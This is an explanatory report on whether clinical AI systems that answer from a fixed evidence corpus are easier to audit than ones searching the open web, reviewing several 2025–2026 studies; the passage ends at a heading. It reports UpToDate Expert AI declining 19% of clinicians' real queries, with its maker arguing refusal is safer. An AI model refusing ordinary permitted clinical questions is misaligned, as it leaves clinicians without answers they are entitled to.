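# Are clinical AI systems limited to a fixed evidence corpus more auditable than those that search the open web?

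## What are closed-evidence and open-retrieval clinical systems, and what does auditing them mean?

Clinical question-answering systems are software that answers questions from doctors, nurses and pharmacists in writing, usually with references. Current systems run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Clinicians have adopted these systems quickly. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of OpenEvidence, a free tool for US clinicians, at more than one million questions a day. OpenEvidence's competitors include UpToDate Expert AI from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, AI Mode from the medical reference company AMBOSS, and ChatGPT for Clinicians from OpenAI.

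A clinical AI system's corpus is the set of documents it can draw on. A closed-evidence system may answer only from a fixed corpus that someone chose in advance. An open-retrieval system searches the live web when it receives a question and answers from what it finds.

Makers of closed-evidence systems present the restriction as a reason to trust them. Wolters Kluwer, in *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*, promises that every answer from Expert AI is traceable. Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim in *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination*. They wrote that the auditability of January Mirror, a closed-evidence system whose maker employs most of them, "is not achievable with web retrieval". Whether that is true depends on how these systems produce an answer and what a reviewer would have to check.

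### From question to cited answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Feng and colleagues print a question that will serve as an example throughout: which routine laboratory tests does a patient need every year after bariatric surgery? (Bariatric surgery is surgery for weight loss. It changes how the body absorbs food, and patients can run short of vitamins and minerals years later.)

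The software first turns the question into a search query. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* describes this as breaking the question into its core elements, which here might be the operation, the blood tests and the yearly interval. A search program then compares the query with the passages in the corpus and returns those that share its words or are close to it in meaning. This can produce far more text than anyone wants to use, so a ranking step orders the passages and keeps the best few. Some makers use separate models for these jobs. In *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a 2025 interview published by Sequoia Capital, an OpenEvidence investor, OpenEvidence's chief executive Daniel Nadler described about half a dozen models handing tasks to one another.

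The software then combines the instructions, the question and the chosen passages into the prompt, the full text that goes to the language model. This step matters for auditing because the model works from the few passages in the prompt rather than the whole corpus. If a passage about vitamin A ranked just below the cutoff, the model writes its answer as though that passage did not exist.

The answer and its citations come last. Citations differ between systems. In OpenAI's web search tool for developers, each citation gives a page's URL and title, and the start and end of the passage in the answer that draws on it. Anthropic's equivalent includes an excerpt from the source. UpToDate Expert AI links to the relevant UpToDate article.

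*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu, 2026) adds a background log that records the inputs, retrieved evidence and steps behind each answer. The framework is a design with no prototype. According to the paper, early decision-support programs were auditable because they applied fixed rules that people had written from guidelines, and anyone could read those rules and trace the path from input to recommendation. A language model has no such rules to read, so auditing it depends heavily on citations and logs.

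### What "closed evidence" restricts

"Closed evidence" sounds like a single property. In practice it bundles three restrictions, and a system can have one without the others.

A source restriction limits which documents or sites the system may use. A frozen system uses a snapshot of those documents, which is a dated copy that doesn't change. A memory restriction limits the model's use of its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without any retrieved document.

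OpenAI's web search settings for developers show that restricting sources and freezing content are independent choices. One setting limits the search to an allow-list of up to 100 approved domains. Another selects either the live internet or saved web content. A developer can search ten approved medical sites live, or search saved content without an allow-list. By default, the search is live and unfiltered.

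A maker can control which passages reach the prompt, but the model may still draw on what it learned in training, even when told to use only those passages. Hosseinian and colleagues attributed one error to this parametric knowledge: GPT-5.2, which had web access, chose an outdated blood-sugar target for diabetes in pregnancy. The same thing could happen with a closed corpus, since restricting the corpus doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

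OpenEvidence partly addresses this. Nadler said that the company trains its models on peer-reviewed literature and material from US health agencies, with no connection to the public internet. This improves what a model memorizes, but the model can still answer from memory. An answer based on a trial that the model half-recalls from training is no easier to trace when the trial was peer-reviewed.

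Five designs cover most of the range.

| Design | Allowed sources | Frozen? | Limit on parametric memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot | Documents in one dated copy | Yes | None, unless the maker adds one | None of the products here |
| Editorially maintained corpus | A publisher's own articles, sometimes with selected guidelines | No, editors revise it | Makers promise exclusive sourcing but do not explain how they enforce it | UpToDate Expert AI, AMBOSS AI Mode |
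| Regularly updated literature index | Journals, guidelines, regulatory documents | No, it grows | Maker limits what its own models learn | OpenEvidence |
| Live search under an allow-list | Pages on approved sites | No | None stated | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| Unrestricted web search | Any page the search reaches | No | None stated | General-purpose chatbots with search on |

A corpus is "fixed" if someone chose its sources before the question arrived. The text can still change, and none of these makers describes its product as a frozen snapshot. Wolters Kluwer says that Expert AI draws solely on UpToDate, about 10,000 topics that some 7,600 clinical experts write and that editors keep revising as new studies appear. The same question can therefore be answered from different text in March and in June. Each topic summarizes research and cites it, so a reader who wants the original study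 has to go from the answer to the topic and then to the paper. The company says that the product uses several language models, more than 30 "agents" (programs that each handle part of the work) and over 250 pieces of clinical logic and instructions. It does not name the models, and it calls the rest proprietary.

AMBOSS describes a slightly wider corpus, made up of its own articles, a drug database and selected outside sources such as US clinical guidelines. AI Mode links to the originals and points out where they disagree. AMBOSS says it has also trained the tool to tell the user when it finds nothing relevant. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence is missing or insufficient. AMBOSS adds in its *AI Mode Clinical Care FAQs* that it sends each request to large language models through secure APIs, which are connections between programs. That wording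 suggests general models from outside suppliers, whose memory would hold much more than AMBOSS's articles, but the company names neither the models nor the guidelines.

OpenEvidence is the hardest system to classify. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes it as RAG on curated sources, and Nadler's account of models with no link to the public internet also places it on the closed side. But its corpus is much larger than a reference work. OpenEvidence's 2023 announcement *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes a proprietary retrieval algorithm that chooses among "millions and millions" of papers, guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials. The corpus also grows through content agreements, and OpenEvidence's *Announcements* list agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s publisher in February 2025 and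 with the JAMA Network that June. Hoy's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*, an answer for users of the Mayo Clinic's library, calls the extent of the content "unclear", although a Mayo Clinic programme supported the product's launch.

Elsevier, another medical publisher, tells users a bit more about its nursing tool. Its help page *What content sources does ClinicalKey for Nursing AI use?* lists categories such as full-text journals, article abstracts, society guidelines, reference books and government publications. These categories are useful, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether a particular guideline is included, or whether the system had the full text of a given paper or only its abstract.

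ChatGPT for Clinicians sits between the closed and open designs. An OpenAI spokesperson described its live search as a "constrained web search of trusted sources", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The examples were the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and professional medical societies. The only medical society named in the article is the American Hospital Association, which is a trade body for hospitals. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, says that the system chooses which sources to use for each question, but it gives no list of approved sites. A published list would clarify which organizations are included. Pages on approved sites could still change, however, so an FDA page would remain on the allow-list even if the FDA rewrote it.

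The most open systems are general-purpose models whose web search is not restricted to a list of sites. Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with three of them: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

### Six tests of auditability

Auditability is how well a reviewer can establish what an answer was based on and whether that basis was sound. But Alu uses the word only for logging and calls tracing each claim to a reference "source verification", while regulators refer instead to transparency and documentation.

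A single overall score for verifiability does not work very well. Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers was easier to verify, then measured agreement among physicians who had judged the same pair. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they reached 9% for verifiability, compared with 23% to 38% for accuracy, usefulness and the other qualities. About two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations, which probably lowered agreement. Still, "easy to verify" seems to mean different things to different physicians, so it is better to ask about its parts separately.

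Feng and colleagues print two answers to the bariatric question, with the names of the systems hidden, and both appeal to the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery (ASMBS). According to one, ASMBS guidelines recommend blood tests every three months in the first year after surgery, every six months in the second, and yearly from then on. According to the other, ASMBS guidance is for nutrient checks every three to six months in the first year and yearly after that. In the second year, a patient would be tested twice under the first schedule and once under the other.

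To identify the source of a statement, a reviewer needs its provenance, which is the record of the document, version, date and passage it came from. Both answers name a society, but a society can publish many documents and revise them, so "ASMBS guidelines recommend" provides none of these details unless a citation supplies them.

With the document open, the reviewer can check citation support, which is whether the passage supports the claim in the answer. The two schedules may come from different ASMBS documents, they may concern different things, since one answer is about blood testing and the other about nutrient assessment, or one of the answers may be wrong. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right, but a reader with both passages could probably find out in a few minutes.

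A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. The model may have learned the six-month interval in training, written it from memory, and attached a retrieved passage that happened to agree. Citation faithfulness requires that the passage both support the claim and have influenced the model to make it. An auditor can't establish that influence by reading the answer and the passage, and has to intervene, for instance by changing "six months" to "five months" in the retrieved passage and asking again. If the answer is still six months, the model probably wasn't relying on the passage. This matters even when the claim is correct, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old interval after the society changes it.

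If a patient develops a deficiency, the hospital may want to know eighteen months later what the doctor saw and why. Answering that requires replay, which means reconstructing the evidence and settings that produced a given answer. Replay requires the exact wording of the question, the state of the corpus, the retrieved passages, the prompt, and the model's version and settings. Feng and colleagues had no version number for the OpenEvidence system they tested, so they could identify it only as the version available on June 15, 2026. For the general-purpose models, they fixed the settings that control randomness but left web search on, so a later run could find different pages.

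Omissions are harder to audit than errors because an omission has no citation to check. One of the two answers includes vitamin A, especially after bypass-type operations, but the other leaves it out of its yearly nutritional tests. To find out why, a reviewer would have to check whether the corpus had a passage on vitamin A, whether the search found it, whether ranking dropped it, or whether the model had it in the prompt and didn't use it. A closed corpus has an advantage here in principle, because it is finite and someone can search it for what is missing, which nobody can do with the whole web. The size of that advantage depends on who can search the corpus. An UpToDate subscriber can look through the topics that Expert AI draws on, but a user of OpenEvidence has no comparable way to find out what its index contains.

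All the other tests depend on access. Hoy notes that searching OpenEvidence requires an account, and that an account requires a National Provider Identifier, which the US government issues to health care providers. Most medical librarians don't have one, although their job includes judging sources. UBC Wiki, a guide for librarians, quotes one of them, Michelle Kraft, who says she is "locked out" and can't assess the tool's sources or search precision. ChatGPT for Clinicians also admits only verified US clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI requires a subscription, and its links lead to UpToDate's own content. The open web can do better on this test because anyone can read an FDA page, but a journal's paywall is the same whichever system cites the article.

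Each of the three restrictions should help with only some of these tests. Restricting the sources makes it easier to identify them and to find omissions. Freezing them helps with replay if someone also keeps the model version and settings. Faithfulness depends mostly on the restriction on memory, which makers explain least. None of the restrictions gives outsiders access. Nor do they guarantee that the sources support the answer, because a model can misread a carefully chosen guideline as easily as a web page.

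### Traceable is not the same as correct

An answer can do well on all six tests and still be wrong. If the society changed its testing schedule last spring but a closed corpus still holds the older edition, the system can retrieve the old schedule, report it exactly, link to the right page and log every step. A reviewer could follow the whole path, but the schedule would still be wrong. Conversely, a model with no retrieval may state the current schedule correctly from memory but leave nothing for anyone to check.

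January Mirror, for example, got 15 of 120 examination questions wrong, yet all 60 answers in a random sample passed a citation check that included whether the evidence logically supported the chosen answer. A random half of the 120 would contain seven or eight of the wrong answers on average, and is extremely unlikely to contain none. So some wrong answers almost certainly passed as well-supported.

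A claim can be fully traceable even when the evidence for it is weak. In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced a feature that grades the evidence behind an answer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. An A means the evidence comes from the best study designs achievable for the question, a D means it comes from case reports, laboratory findings or similar, and a U means the system could not assign a grade. The grades help a reviewer judge whether the basis of an answer was sound, which a citation alone does not, but a model also produces the grades, and a reviewer would want to know how it arrived at each one.

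Auditability helps people find and repair mistakes. If a hospital can trace the wrong testing schedule to an old edition of the guideline, it can have that edition replaced and, with adequate logs, look for other answers that relied on it. If the schedule came from what the model learned in training, the hospital may learn that the answer was wrong but not why, or which other answers have the same problem.

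## What have direct comparisons of closed and open systems found?

Since 2025, researchers have compared closed-evidence and open-retrieval systems several times, mostly to learn which kind gives better answers. No one in these studies checked the citations of both kinds against their sources, which is necessary to support a claim that one kind is more auditable. The studies are still relevant because one is the basis for the boldest claim for closed systems, and another comes close to isolating the effect of restricting a system's sources.

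### A closed system on a specialist examination

The claim that web retrieval cannot match January Mirror's auditability comes from a test that Hosseinian and colleagues reported in February 2026. The test used 120 multiple-choice questions that the Endocrine Society wrote for endocrinologists preparing for board certification. Each question describes a patient, including examination findings and laboratory results, and has one best answer.

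Mirror's corpus has three tiers: guidelines from medical societies, articles from prominent peer-reviewed journals, and landmark clinical trials. Several components, each built for one type of question, such as diagnosis or treatment, propose answers with supporting evidence. A final component chooses among these answers based on the quality of the evidence and how far the other components agree. The comparison models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which could run unlimited web searches and were instructed to prefer society guidelines and peer-reviewed articles.

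Mirror got 105 questions right, or 87.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 74.6%, GPT-5 74.0% and Gemini 69.8%. Endocrinologists who had used the questions for self-assessment, under uncontrolled conditions, averaged 62.3%. Mirror's lead over GPT-5.2 was widest on the 30 hardest questions, where Mirror got 23 right and GPT-5.2 got 16.

The reported figures for GPT-5.2 are slightly inconsistent. It answered 16 of 30 hard questions correctly, 57 of 71 medium ones and 18 of 19 easy ones, which makes 91 of 120, or 75.8%. Its reported overall accuracy is 74.6%, which matches 91 out of 122 but no whole number of correct answers out of 120. The right answer was reportedly among its top two choices 85.25% of the time, which also matches a total of 122 (104 out of 122). A wrong denominator would plausibly explain the discrepancy. Using 75.8% reduces Mirror's lead from 12.9 points to 11.7, which makes little difference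 to the comparison.

It is much less clear that the closed corpus produced the lead. Hosseinian and colleagues acknowledge that corpus quality, retrieval method and web access all differed at once, and that their corpus may simply have suited this examination. The systems were also designed to reason differently, and GPT-5.2's mistakes in the two cases they describe at length look more like errors in reasoning than in sourcing. In one, a pregnant woman needed treatment for diabetes but had skipped her insulin in an earlier pregnancy because she feared needles. GPT-5.2 chose insulin, the standard treatment, and suggested that her partner give the injections. Mirror chose metformin, the correct answer. In the other, a man had bled into both adrenal glands after a COVID-19 vaccine. GPT-5.2 recognized the rare clotting disorder behind the bleeding but treated that first, when the immediate danger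 was adrenal failure. A better-chosen corpus might have helped with the first case, but it's hard to see how it would have helped with the second.

Another result supports the same conclusion. The team gave a baseline model hand-picked passages for each question and treated its score as an upper bound, which Mirror approached but did not reach. So a model without Mirror's reasoning components did at least as well as Mirror once it had the right passages, which either a closed or an open system could supply. To separate the effect of the corpus from that of the reasoning components, someone would have to run GPT-5.2 on Mirror's corpus or Mirror's components on the open web.

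The claim about auditability rests on a separate citation check, which all 60 sampled answers passed. For each answer, a clinical reviewer who had not helped develop Mirror checked whether the cited source was in the corpus, whether Mirror had quoted or paraphrased it accurately, and whether the evidence supported the chosen answer.

Hosseinian and colleagues report 95% Wilson confidence intervals for their accuracy figures but not for their citation results. When all *n* items in a sample pass, the lower end of that interval is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²). For 60 answers this is 60 / 63.84, or about 94%, so the perfect citation score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

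That calculation assumes the reviewer's judgments were correct. There was only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed, and some of the 60 answers that passed were almost certainly wrong. The first of the three checks is also easy for a closed system to pass, because its software retrieves only from the corpus. Even so, 60 out of 60 is good evidence that Mirror's citations usually match their sources on questions of this type.

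The audit provides no evidence about web retrieval, because the rival systems only had to pick an answer and the reviewer did not check their citations. Hosseinian and colleagues argue that web sources vary in quality and that their provenance may be unclear. That is a fair reason to expect worse audit results from web search, but it does not show that good results are impossible. A model that searches the web and links to the right page of a society's guideline could pass all three checks, except for the requirement that the source be in Mirror's corpus.

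The paper also reports that guidelines are the highest tier of evidence in 41.7% of answers, but that 74.2% of answers cite at least one guideline. These percentages should be equal because guidelines are the top tier. The 41.7% may be a share of citations rather than answers, because the same breakdown gives 33.8% for peer-reviewed literature, which does not match any whole number of the 120 answers. The paper separately reports that 63 of 73 treatment answers agreed with the relevant guideline. This seems to be the same result as Mirror's accuracy on those questions, which was also 63 of 73.

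Outsiders can't settle these issues because neither the evaluation materials nor the system's ranking rules are public. The Endocrine Society holds the copyright in the questions, and the authors withhold the ranking rules as proprietary. Four of the six authors work for January AI, which makes Mirror, and the other two advise the company.

### Changing only the allowed sites

Perplexity, which sells AI-assisted web search, lets developers restrict a search to sites they choose. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, neurologists and researchers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, used this setting for a cleaner experiment in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025). Their 130 questions were based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half were factual and half were about a described patient.

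The researchers put each question to three Perplexity models, four times on the open web and four times with an allow-list of two sites, the Academy's own and that of its journals. They also asked OpenEvidence each question four times, for a total of 3,640 answers. Two neurologists rated every answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements.

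The allow-list helped all three models. Correct answers from the entry-level model, Sonar, rose from 60% to 78%. Sonar-Pro went from 80% to 88%, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro from 81% to 89%. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%. The allow-list also cut Sonar's share of wrong answers, initially 12%, by about a third. That share hardly changed for the stronger models, whose gains came mostly from incomplete or slightly faulty answers becoming correct.

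Poor sources seem to harm weaker models' answers most. Sonar's odds of a higher rating were half as high when it cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no significant effect. The tests date from March 2025 and used models far behind today's, so avoiding poor sources could well benefit a current model less.

The search stayed live throughout this experiment, which matters for auditability. The allow-list restricted the sources but did not freeze their content, and accuracy still rose. In earlier work on the same questions, the team had given GPT-4o access to only the relevant guidelines, in effect a very small closed corpus. The two stronger Perplexity models with the allow-list scored one or two points higher than that. The comparison is loose because the language models differed, so the margin is weak evidence. Still, these results give no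 sign that fixing the documents makes answers more accurate than choosing the right sites does.

The weakness of this comparison is that the questions came from the Academy's guidelines and the allow-list pointed to the Academy's sites, which came close to telling the system where the answers were. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that they had paraphrased some of the material, that scores stayed below 100%, and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader index that probably includes the Academy's literature. They conclude that using authoritative sources mattered more than using those particular sites.

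The OpenEvidence result can also be read as evidence that much of the gain from the allow-list came from directing the search to the two right sites, rather than from keeping out blogs and news sites. OpenEvidence never cited an unprofessional source, yet it scored 82.5%, close to the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web and a little below their scores with the allow-list. If excluding unprofessional sources were the main benefit, one would expect OpenEvidence to score nearer 88%. The gap is small and the underlying models differ, so this is only suggestive. If this reading is right, the gain may be harder to get in practice, because a doctor's question doesn't come with a list of the right sites. Masanneck and colleagues propose a test that asks the same questions but allows only European neurology guidelines.

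They also suggest that one model could choose an allow-list for each question and pass it to a second model that searches and answers. This would make narrow lists practical outside neurology. An auditor would also have to check each list, because a bad one could exclude the right guideline from the search.

The allow-list made the sources predictable, since every citation had to lead to one of two sites, and it made the answers more consistent. Sonar's four open-web answers did not all get the same rating for almost a third of the questions, compared with under a fifth for the stronger models with the allow-list. OpenEvidence returned identical answers each time, which the team attributed to caching: the server had probably stored its first answer and sent it again. Caching can make a system look reproducible for a week without helping anyone reconstruct an answer a year later. The team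 classified each cited source as professional or not, but did not check whether it supported the answer.

### Physicians' own questions, with opposite winners

Examinations and guideline quizzes have predetermined answers. Two larger studies from June 2026 instead used questions that clinicians had typed into an AI system during their work. General-purpose models with web search performed better than OpenEvidence in one study and worse in the other.

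The first comparison began as a smaller paper. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two public question sets. *Nature Medicine* published a much-changed version on June 12, 2026, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The researchers work at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin.

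The published version has three stages. The first used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI question set with scoring rubrics written by physicians, and three frontier models judged the answers by majority vote. The third used 100 queries that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's own secure version of GPT. Twelve physicians, three per answer, graded the responses on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models had search switched on in every stage. The third stage also included the AI summary above Google's search results, as an example of what any clinician can get for free.

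The scores in the first two columns come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the rest come from the *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) | Refused clinicians' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
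| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 | 19% |

The general-purpose models led at every stage, but the margins varied widely. On MedQA, Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. On HealthBench, the gap was large. On the clinicians' queries, all twelve physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools, although they often gave the same answer slightly different scores. The systems did not differ significantly in how often the physicians flagged harmful or invented content.

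OpenEvidence's worst result was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". In the *Peer Review File*, they later sorted the notes that physicians had attached to low scores. Consistent with that conclusion, OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganized answers but only 4 of the 20 about factual errors. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reported this tally as 52 errors by OpenEvidence against 8 by Gemini. That overstates the tally, because the notes were optional and one note could count under several headings.

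How to interpret UpToDate's score depends on how its refusals were counted. If the physicians gave each refusal the lowest mark of 1, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, level with the general-purpose models. If refusals were left out of the average, its answers were weaker than those models' answers. The Medical Republic reported that the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, UpToDate's publisher, defended the refusals, saying that declining a vague or risky question may be safer than answering it. Whether a refusal deserves a low mark is a separate question from whether users can tell from it that the corpus lacks an answer.

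Reviewers had objected to the first version because OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only judge, and another OpenAI model ranked first. They also objected that the general-purpose models might have seen the public questions in training, and that the team had used the clinical tools through a web browser but the general-purpose models through APIs, where it could control their settings. Vishwanath and colleagues responded to the concerns about OpenAI and training data by adding the panel of three judges and the clinicians' queries, which had never been public. On the difference in access, they replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. One reviewer still found it circular for frontier models to judge frontier models, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' grades as its main evidence.

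A difference in timing also remained. The team put the MedQA and HealthBench questions to the clinical tools between September and November 2025, but tested the newer general-purpose models on them in February 2026. Only the clinicians' queries went to every system in the same month.

The tools' makers criticized the study more harshly than outside experts did. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging that test questions were contaminated and that the researchers had not disclosed a conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that it had declined. Eric Oermann, who led the research, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. Wolters Kluwer objected that nobody could reproduce the sample, and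 the researchers have released only their rubric and some example queries. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed thought the clinicians' queries were the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that ratings of answers to such queries favor frontier models because those models write more fluently.

Two weeks after the article appeared, Feng and colleagues reported the opposite result. They used questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026, and had a model reword them lightly to protect privacy. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 completed the survey. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with two anonymous answers side by side, and said which was better on each of five qualities. This produced 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions.

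OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, the physicians preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. They preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8, its closest rival on accuracy, in 38% of comparisons.

The authors come from the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford and the University of Washington, among other institutions, and none is affiliated with OpenEvidence. But the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. As safeguards, the authors fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published every question, answer and rating. Skeptics can therefore recheck the ratings, which is impossible with the NYU Langone queries, though they cannot check who chose to take part.

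### Where the disagreement comes from

Each study took its questions from users of the kind of product that performed better. Clinicians may use a chatbot to think through a complicated case and OpenEvidence to look up a dose or a guideline, so each set of questions probably suited the tool its users had chosen. Feng and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and it surely accounts for part of the results.

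The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two teams got opposite results, because both also used questions from HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence 25 points behind GPT-5.2 on their HealthBench questions. Feng and colleagues tried 187 HealthBench questions as a check, and OpenEvidence again came first on all five qualities, though by smaller margins.

One possible explanation is the grading method. In the NYU Langone study, models graded the HealthBench answers against a rubric, which rewards an answer for covering the listed points. In the other study, specialists used their own judgment to compare two answers. Using models instead of people as judges probably does not explain the difference by itself. When Feng and colleagues had three frontier models repeat their physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, even though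 they ranked the other systems quite differently and GPT-5.5 noticeably favored its own answers.

Another possible explanation is how the answers were collected and shown to the graders. Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers through an API, to avoid the formatting damage and cut-off text that copying from the web page can cause, and displayed all answers in one format. Vishwanath and colleagues used the web page and kept each system's own layout, because layout is part of what clinicians use. Both choices are defensible, but only in the second study could the scores reflect differences in layout. OpenEvidence fell furthest behind in that study on clarity and organization, so presentation could explain a good share of the gap.

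The products had also changed between the two rounds of physicians' grades, which were four months apart. Of the three general-purpose models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both. The graders differed too. Feng and colleagues describe the other study's twelve graders as coming from a single institution, with no known matching of questions to their specialties. Their own 149 graders were the 1.2% of people emailed by the company who finished the survey, and about half had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, though less strongly on most qualities, so familiarity seems to explain some of its lead but not all.

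A comparison from November 2026 suggests that the type of task matters too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, a Chinese medical model called Baichuan-M4 and eight general-purpose models on 1,536 items in Chinese. OpenEvidence came first when a system had to interpret a full laboratory report with no question attached, but seventh when the question was explicit and the case contained only the facts needed to answer it. All ten systems scored above 97% on multiple-choice questions about guidelines, so those questions could not distinguish between them.

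This is not quite a replication, because Zhao and colleagues tested the general-purpose models without retrieval. The study therefore compares OpenEvidence with models relying on their training alone, rather than with web search. They also used OpenEvidence through its website and submitted each item only once. No later study has repeated the comparison using questions from a neutral source and testing every system under the same conditions. Until one does, neither June result reliably shows that closed systems answer better or worse than open ones.

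### What the physicians judged when they judged verifiability

The June studies do not really conflict on auditability, because only one of them examined it. In the second round of review, a reviewer complained that Vishwanath and colleagues still had not compared citation quality, and the team agreed to list this as a limitation. They found that general-purpose models wrote better answers, but did not establish whether a reader could have traced those answers to any source.

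Feng and colleagues asked physicians about source quality and verifiability. The physicians in the main analysis saw no citations, so they could judge these only from the wording, such as the mention of a society or a trial. The other 49 physicians also saw the citations. The table gives OpenEvidence's lead in each condition, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

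| Quality | Citations hidden | Citations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 |

OpenEvidence's lead was larger on every measure when physicians could see the citations, and it grew most for verifiability. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in these studies that physicians find a curated system easier to check than web search. But the lead also grew by about 20 points for completeness, and showing references does not make an answer's text more complete. Either the visible references improved the physicians' opinion of the whole answer, or this second group was more favorable to OpenEvidence from the start. Citations can also reveal which product wrote an answer, which is why they were hidden in the main analysis. The lead grew by about 13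 points more for verifiability than for completeness, and that extra increase is the part most likely to reflect the citations themselves.

The median physician took 127 seconds to submit a comparison, including the time to read two answers and rate them on five qualities. Few can have opened the cited papers and looked for the relevant passage. A list of journal articles looks easy to verify whether or not the articles support the answer, so these ratings record physicians' impressions and can't replace checking the citations.

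Zhao and colleagues came closer to scoring something a reviewer could use. In the laboratory cases, systems earned points at one stage for stating the relevant rule and naming a source for it, and at the next for applying the rule correctly to the patient. The ten systems averaged 37% of the points for applying rules but only 17% for stating and sourcing them. OpenEvidence scored highest for applying rules, with 70%, while Baichuan-M4 scored highest for stating and sourcing them, with only 34%. The test was somewhat harsh, since the prompt did not ask for sources and the expected ones were mostly Chinese guidelines. But if a system gave a correct conclusion in a real case file without naming a source, a reviewer would still have no source to check.

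## Do the cited sources support what the answers say?

To check a citation, someone has to open the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Researchers have done this for systems that search the web, and have run related checks on systems with a fixed corpus. They found many failures in both kinds of system.

### How researchers measure citation support

To check an answer against its sources, a researcher first splits it into separate claims. One sentence in one of the bariatric answers made three claims, giving different testing intervals for the first year, the second year and the years after that. If the cited passage covers only the first year, a researcher who scores each claim separately records one as supported and two as unsupported, while a researcher who scores the whole sentence has to give all three the same score.

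The researcher then matches each statement with the passage or page it cites, and counts statements without a citation separately. A strict check considers only the attached source, even if another reference in the answer supports the claim, because a reader who doubted the claim would follow the attached link.

Next, a person or a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) judges whether the source supports the statement. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* lists six possible verdicts: directly supported, supported with qualification, extrapolatory, contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. Researchers often reduce these to yes or no, which hides some hard cases. For example, if a guideline recommends that doctors consider testing vitamin A after certain operations, and the answer recommends testing it every year, one judge might choose "supported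 with qualification" and another "extrapolatory". In a yes-or-no count, the first verdict would probably become a yes and the second a no.

A citation check should report at least two percentages: the share of cited statements that the sources support, and the share of factual statements that have no citation. Either percentage alone can be misleading. For example, a system that cited a source only for its best-supported statement could score 100% on the first measure and still leave a reviewer with no sources for the rest of the answer.

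### Citations from the open web

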